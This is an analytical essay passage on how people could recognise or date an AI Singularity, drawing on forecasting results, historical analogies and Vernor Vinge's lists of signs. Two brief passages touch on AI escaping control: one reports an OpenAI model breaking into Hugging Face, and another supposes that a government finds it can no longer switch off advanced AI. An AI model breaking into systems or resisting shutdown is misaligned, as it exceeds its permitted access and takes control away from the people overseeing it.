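Conclusions about foresight also depend on which forecasts are checked. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Only one of the five settled by September had come true, and the misses included Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These results suggest that AI is overhyped, whereas Todd's suggest that it is underrated. Both could be right, because headline predictions come mostly from people who want attention, while forecasting panels are made up of people who want to be accurate.

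The best evidence that people really could not foresee AI progress comes from mathematics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to break down. By summer 2026, forecasters had had plenty of time to learn that they were underestimating AI progress. Yet top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, one of seven famous problems for which an American institute had offered a million dollars each. Todd notes that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September. Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

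Still, events correctly given a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty, and Alexander picked this forecast because it had failed. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is an anomaly.

Any loss of foresight seems confined to AI. Forecasts about politics and economics may even be improving, because AI systems now help make them. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems level with the best human forecasters in July. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, found in September that professionals were still slightly ahead in a different contest. A Singularity as Vinge described it should make politics and business hard to predict too, since superhuman minds would soon change them.

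Better AI forecasters also complicate the criterion, because predictability depends on who is predicting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* separates uncertainty that nobody could remove, as in a close sports match, from uncertainty that a better forecaster could. Uncertainty about whether cheap AI labour will replace human workers or make them more productive may be mostly of the second kind. So a superintelligence might see decades ahead while people could not see past next month. If it shared its forecasts honestly, people would have more foresight after the Singularity than before, and a test for lost foresight would give a false negative. A major war could give a false positive, because it would ruin most forecasts even if AI played no part in it.

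### Crossing a horizon without noticing

People who can't foresee what comes next might also fail to notice that a Singularity has already happened. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes remarks Bostrom made to Business Insider, in which he compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon can never return, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before".

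The physics in Bostrom's comparison is right for a large enough black hole, where the forces that would stretch a traveller are weak at the horizon. Near a small one, they would kill her before she reached the horizon. But even with a large black hole, a traveller who had measured its mass and her own path beforehand could calculate when she would cross the horizon and use her clock to tell when it happened. The comparison shows that a Singularity might not *feel* like anything, which is a good reason to rely on measurements instead of impressions.

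It also treats the Singularity as a point of no return. Such a point is harder to observe than a fast machine or a growing economy, because it depends on what people could still do if they tried. For example, a government might believe for years that it could switch off advanced AI, and only discover that it couldn't when it tried.

Seth is more pessimistic. He told Live Science that people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight, for the same reason Kelly gave in 2006: an exponential curve looks steep ahead from any point on it. This is a good argument against relying on the feeling of living at a turning point. It doesn't show that people need hindsight, because someone who decides beforehand what would count as a break can check for it as each new measurement comes in.

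How quickly people recognized a Singularity would depend partly on how fast it happened. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay in which Vinge imagined one experiment that finally gets things right and "transforms the world-in just a matter of hours". Nobody would need a test to notice that, but a transition over twenty years would be much easier to miss. Marcus, also quoted in The Week, doubts that later generations will pick out one "magic moment" as the Singularity, and if they do, he does not expect it to fall in this decade.

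People might not understand a Singularity even in hindsight. Vinge (2010) argued in *The Technological Singularity* that it would differ from farming and industry because the most intelligent players afterwards "would be beyond us". People eventually understood the Industrial Revolution because other people had made it, but the only minds able to explain a Singularity might not be human.

### Who would know first

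The first people to know would probably work at an AI company, because the strongest systems are unreleased. The public learned about the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July only because of the break-in. If a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, everyone else's tests are at least six months out of date.

Even insiders might be slow to notice a Singularity. In 1993 Vinge guessed that the trigger might surprise the researchers themselves, who would have thought they were "just tweaking some parameters". Insiders also don't always keep to one date. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) fairly described Altman's position in July, but by December, according to Sanders, he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Altman sees more unreleased AI than almost anyone, yet in five months he went from placing the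 Singularity in the present to placing it in the future. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have used the word precisely.

For everyone else, the date might depend on where they live and what they do. By the mid-1930s around nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, so a farmer and a city dweller would have given different answers about whether the electric age had begun. In 2026 a mathematician has already seen machines transform her work, while a plumber might have noticed very little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* compares the early days of ChatGPT to the moment before a tsunami, when the sea draws back and most people on the beach, not knowing what this means, carry on as usual.

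### Dating the Industrial Revolution and recessions

Historians usually date the start of Britain's Industrial Revolution to about 1760. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use, and he still expected every country to eventually become as rich as it could and stop growing. A few writers used the phrase "industrial revolution" in the first half of the nineteenth century, but it became the standard English name only after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject in the early 1880s, about 120 years after the supposed start.

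Even then, nobody had agreed on what to measure. In the 1980s the economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley concluded that British growth in the late eighteenth century was much slower than previously estimated, and historians have argued ever since about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was.

Americans date their recessions much faster. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation, announces when each recession began and ended. It uses published statistics on jobs, income, spending and production to look for a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

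| Event | Usual starting date | When people named or announced it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | About 1760 | Early 1880s | About 120 years |
| Great Recession | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| Pandemic recession | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |

The committee is quicker because it knows what it is looking for and has monthly figures. It waits on purpose, since early statistics often need revision and a brief dip may not last. It also uses judgment. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread.

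A mechanical rule would be even faster. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed one that signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. It would have detected past recessions within a few months of their start, but it seems to have given a false alarm in the summer of 2024.

Something similar could work for a Singularity. The Stanford tracker already comes close for the economy, because it fixes its grading rules before the figures arrive. A committee for AI could publish its criteria, wait until several measures agreed, and then name a starting date in the past. People who expect an intelligence explosion may find this too slow. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold during a 12-month delay. A faster rule like Sahm's would suit them better, though it would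 produce some false alarms.

### Vinge's two lists of symptoms

Vinge described the signs people should see as a Singularity approached, and those they should see if it failed to arrive. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that as it approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. Other creative people would share the science-fiction writers' difficulty. Vinge had heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon be commonplace.

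| Sign of approach (1993) | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automation of higher-level work | Appeared, mainly in software and mathematics |
| Mass technological unemployment | Not appeared |
| Creative people in other fields unable to imagine the future | Unclear |
| Radical ideas quickly becoming commonplace | Partly appeared |

Todd reports no large effect on employment so far. The spread of radical ideas is hard to measure, but the idea of the Singularity is one example. Vinge presented it in 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, and the heads of the largest AI companies now argue in public about whether the Singularity has begun.

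The first sign of failure, also from 1993, is that hardware progress stalls because design has not been automated. Vinge expected this to happen in the early 2000s, and to lead to a golden age like Stent's, if the human brain was much more powerful than most researchers believed or if machines could not think at all.

In 2007 Vinge added a fuller list of what would happen if nobody learned to write the necessary software. Creating software would remain a job for software engineers. Ever larger projects would fail so badly that "no amount of money can disguise the failure". Full automation would cause disasters, such as a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers would then stop buying better hardware that they couldn't use, so manufacturers would slow down even without a physical barrier. Data storage, being simple and regular, would stagnate last, leaving people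 with huge databases and no software to exploit them. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their care homes asking where the Singularity was.

| Sign of failure (1993 and 2007) | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware stops improving | Not appeared overall |
| Only software engineers create software | Not appeared |
| Huge software projects collapse | Appeared, but years ago |
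| Full automation causes disasters on Vinge's scale | Not appeared |
| Demand for better hardware dries up | The opposite has happened |
| Databases fill up with nothing to exploit them | Largely the opposite |

Heat almost stopped individual processors from getting faster in the mid-2000s, which could have looked like Vinge's first sign, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by running many processors side by side. A good example of a collapsing project was the national computer programme for Britain's National Health Service, which began in 2002 and which the government decided to dismantle in 2011 after spending billions of pounds. Language models learned from the sort of vast, unread data collections that Vinge expected to go to waste.

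A believer who had only the list of approaching signs could never be wrong, because any sign that appeared would support the Singularity and any that didn't could be called late. A believer who also accepts the list of failures must predict that certain things will *not* happen. Suppose that demand for better hardware had a 50 percent chance of drying up by 2026 if nobody could write the software, and a 5 percent chance if a Singularity was on its way. Had demand dried up, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1, and someone who started at even odds would have lowered her probability of a Singularity to 9 percent. Since it didn't, the ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and her probability rises to about 66 percent. The percentages are invented, but whatever the figures, if one result counts for the Singularity, the other must count against it.

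The comparison is fair because Vinge wrote both lists long before anyone could know which signs would appear, but it covers only two futures. In a third, AI might become very good at most work and then improve no faster than computers always have, because research kept getting harder. That world would have booming demand for chips and plenty of automated software, so it would pass nearly every check on both lists so far. Mass unemployment would not rule it out either, since machines could replace most workers without setting off runaway progress.

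In 2010, Vinge repeated his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030. The year 2030 is now about four years away.
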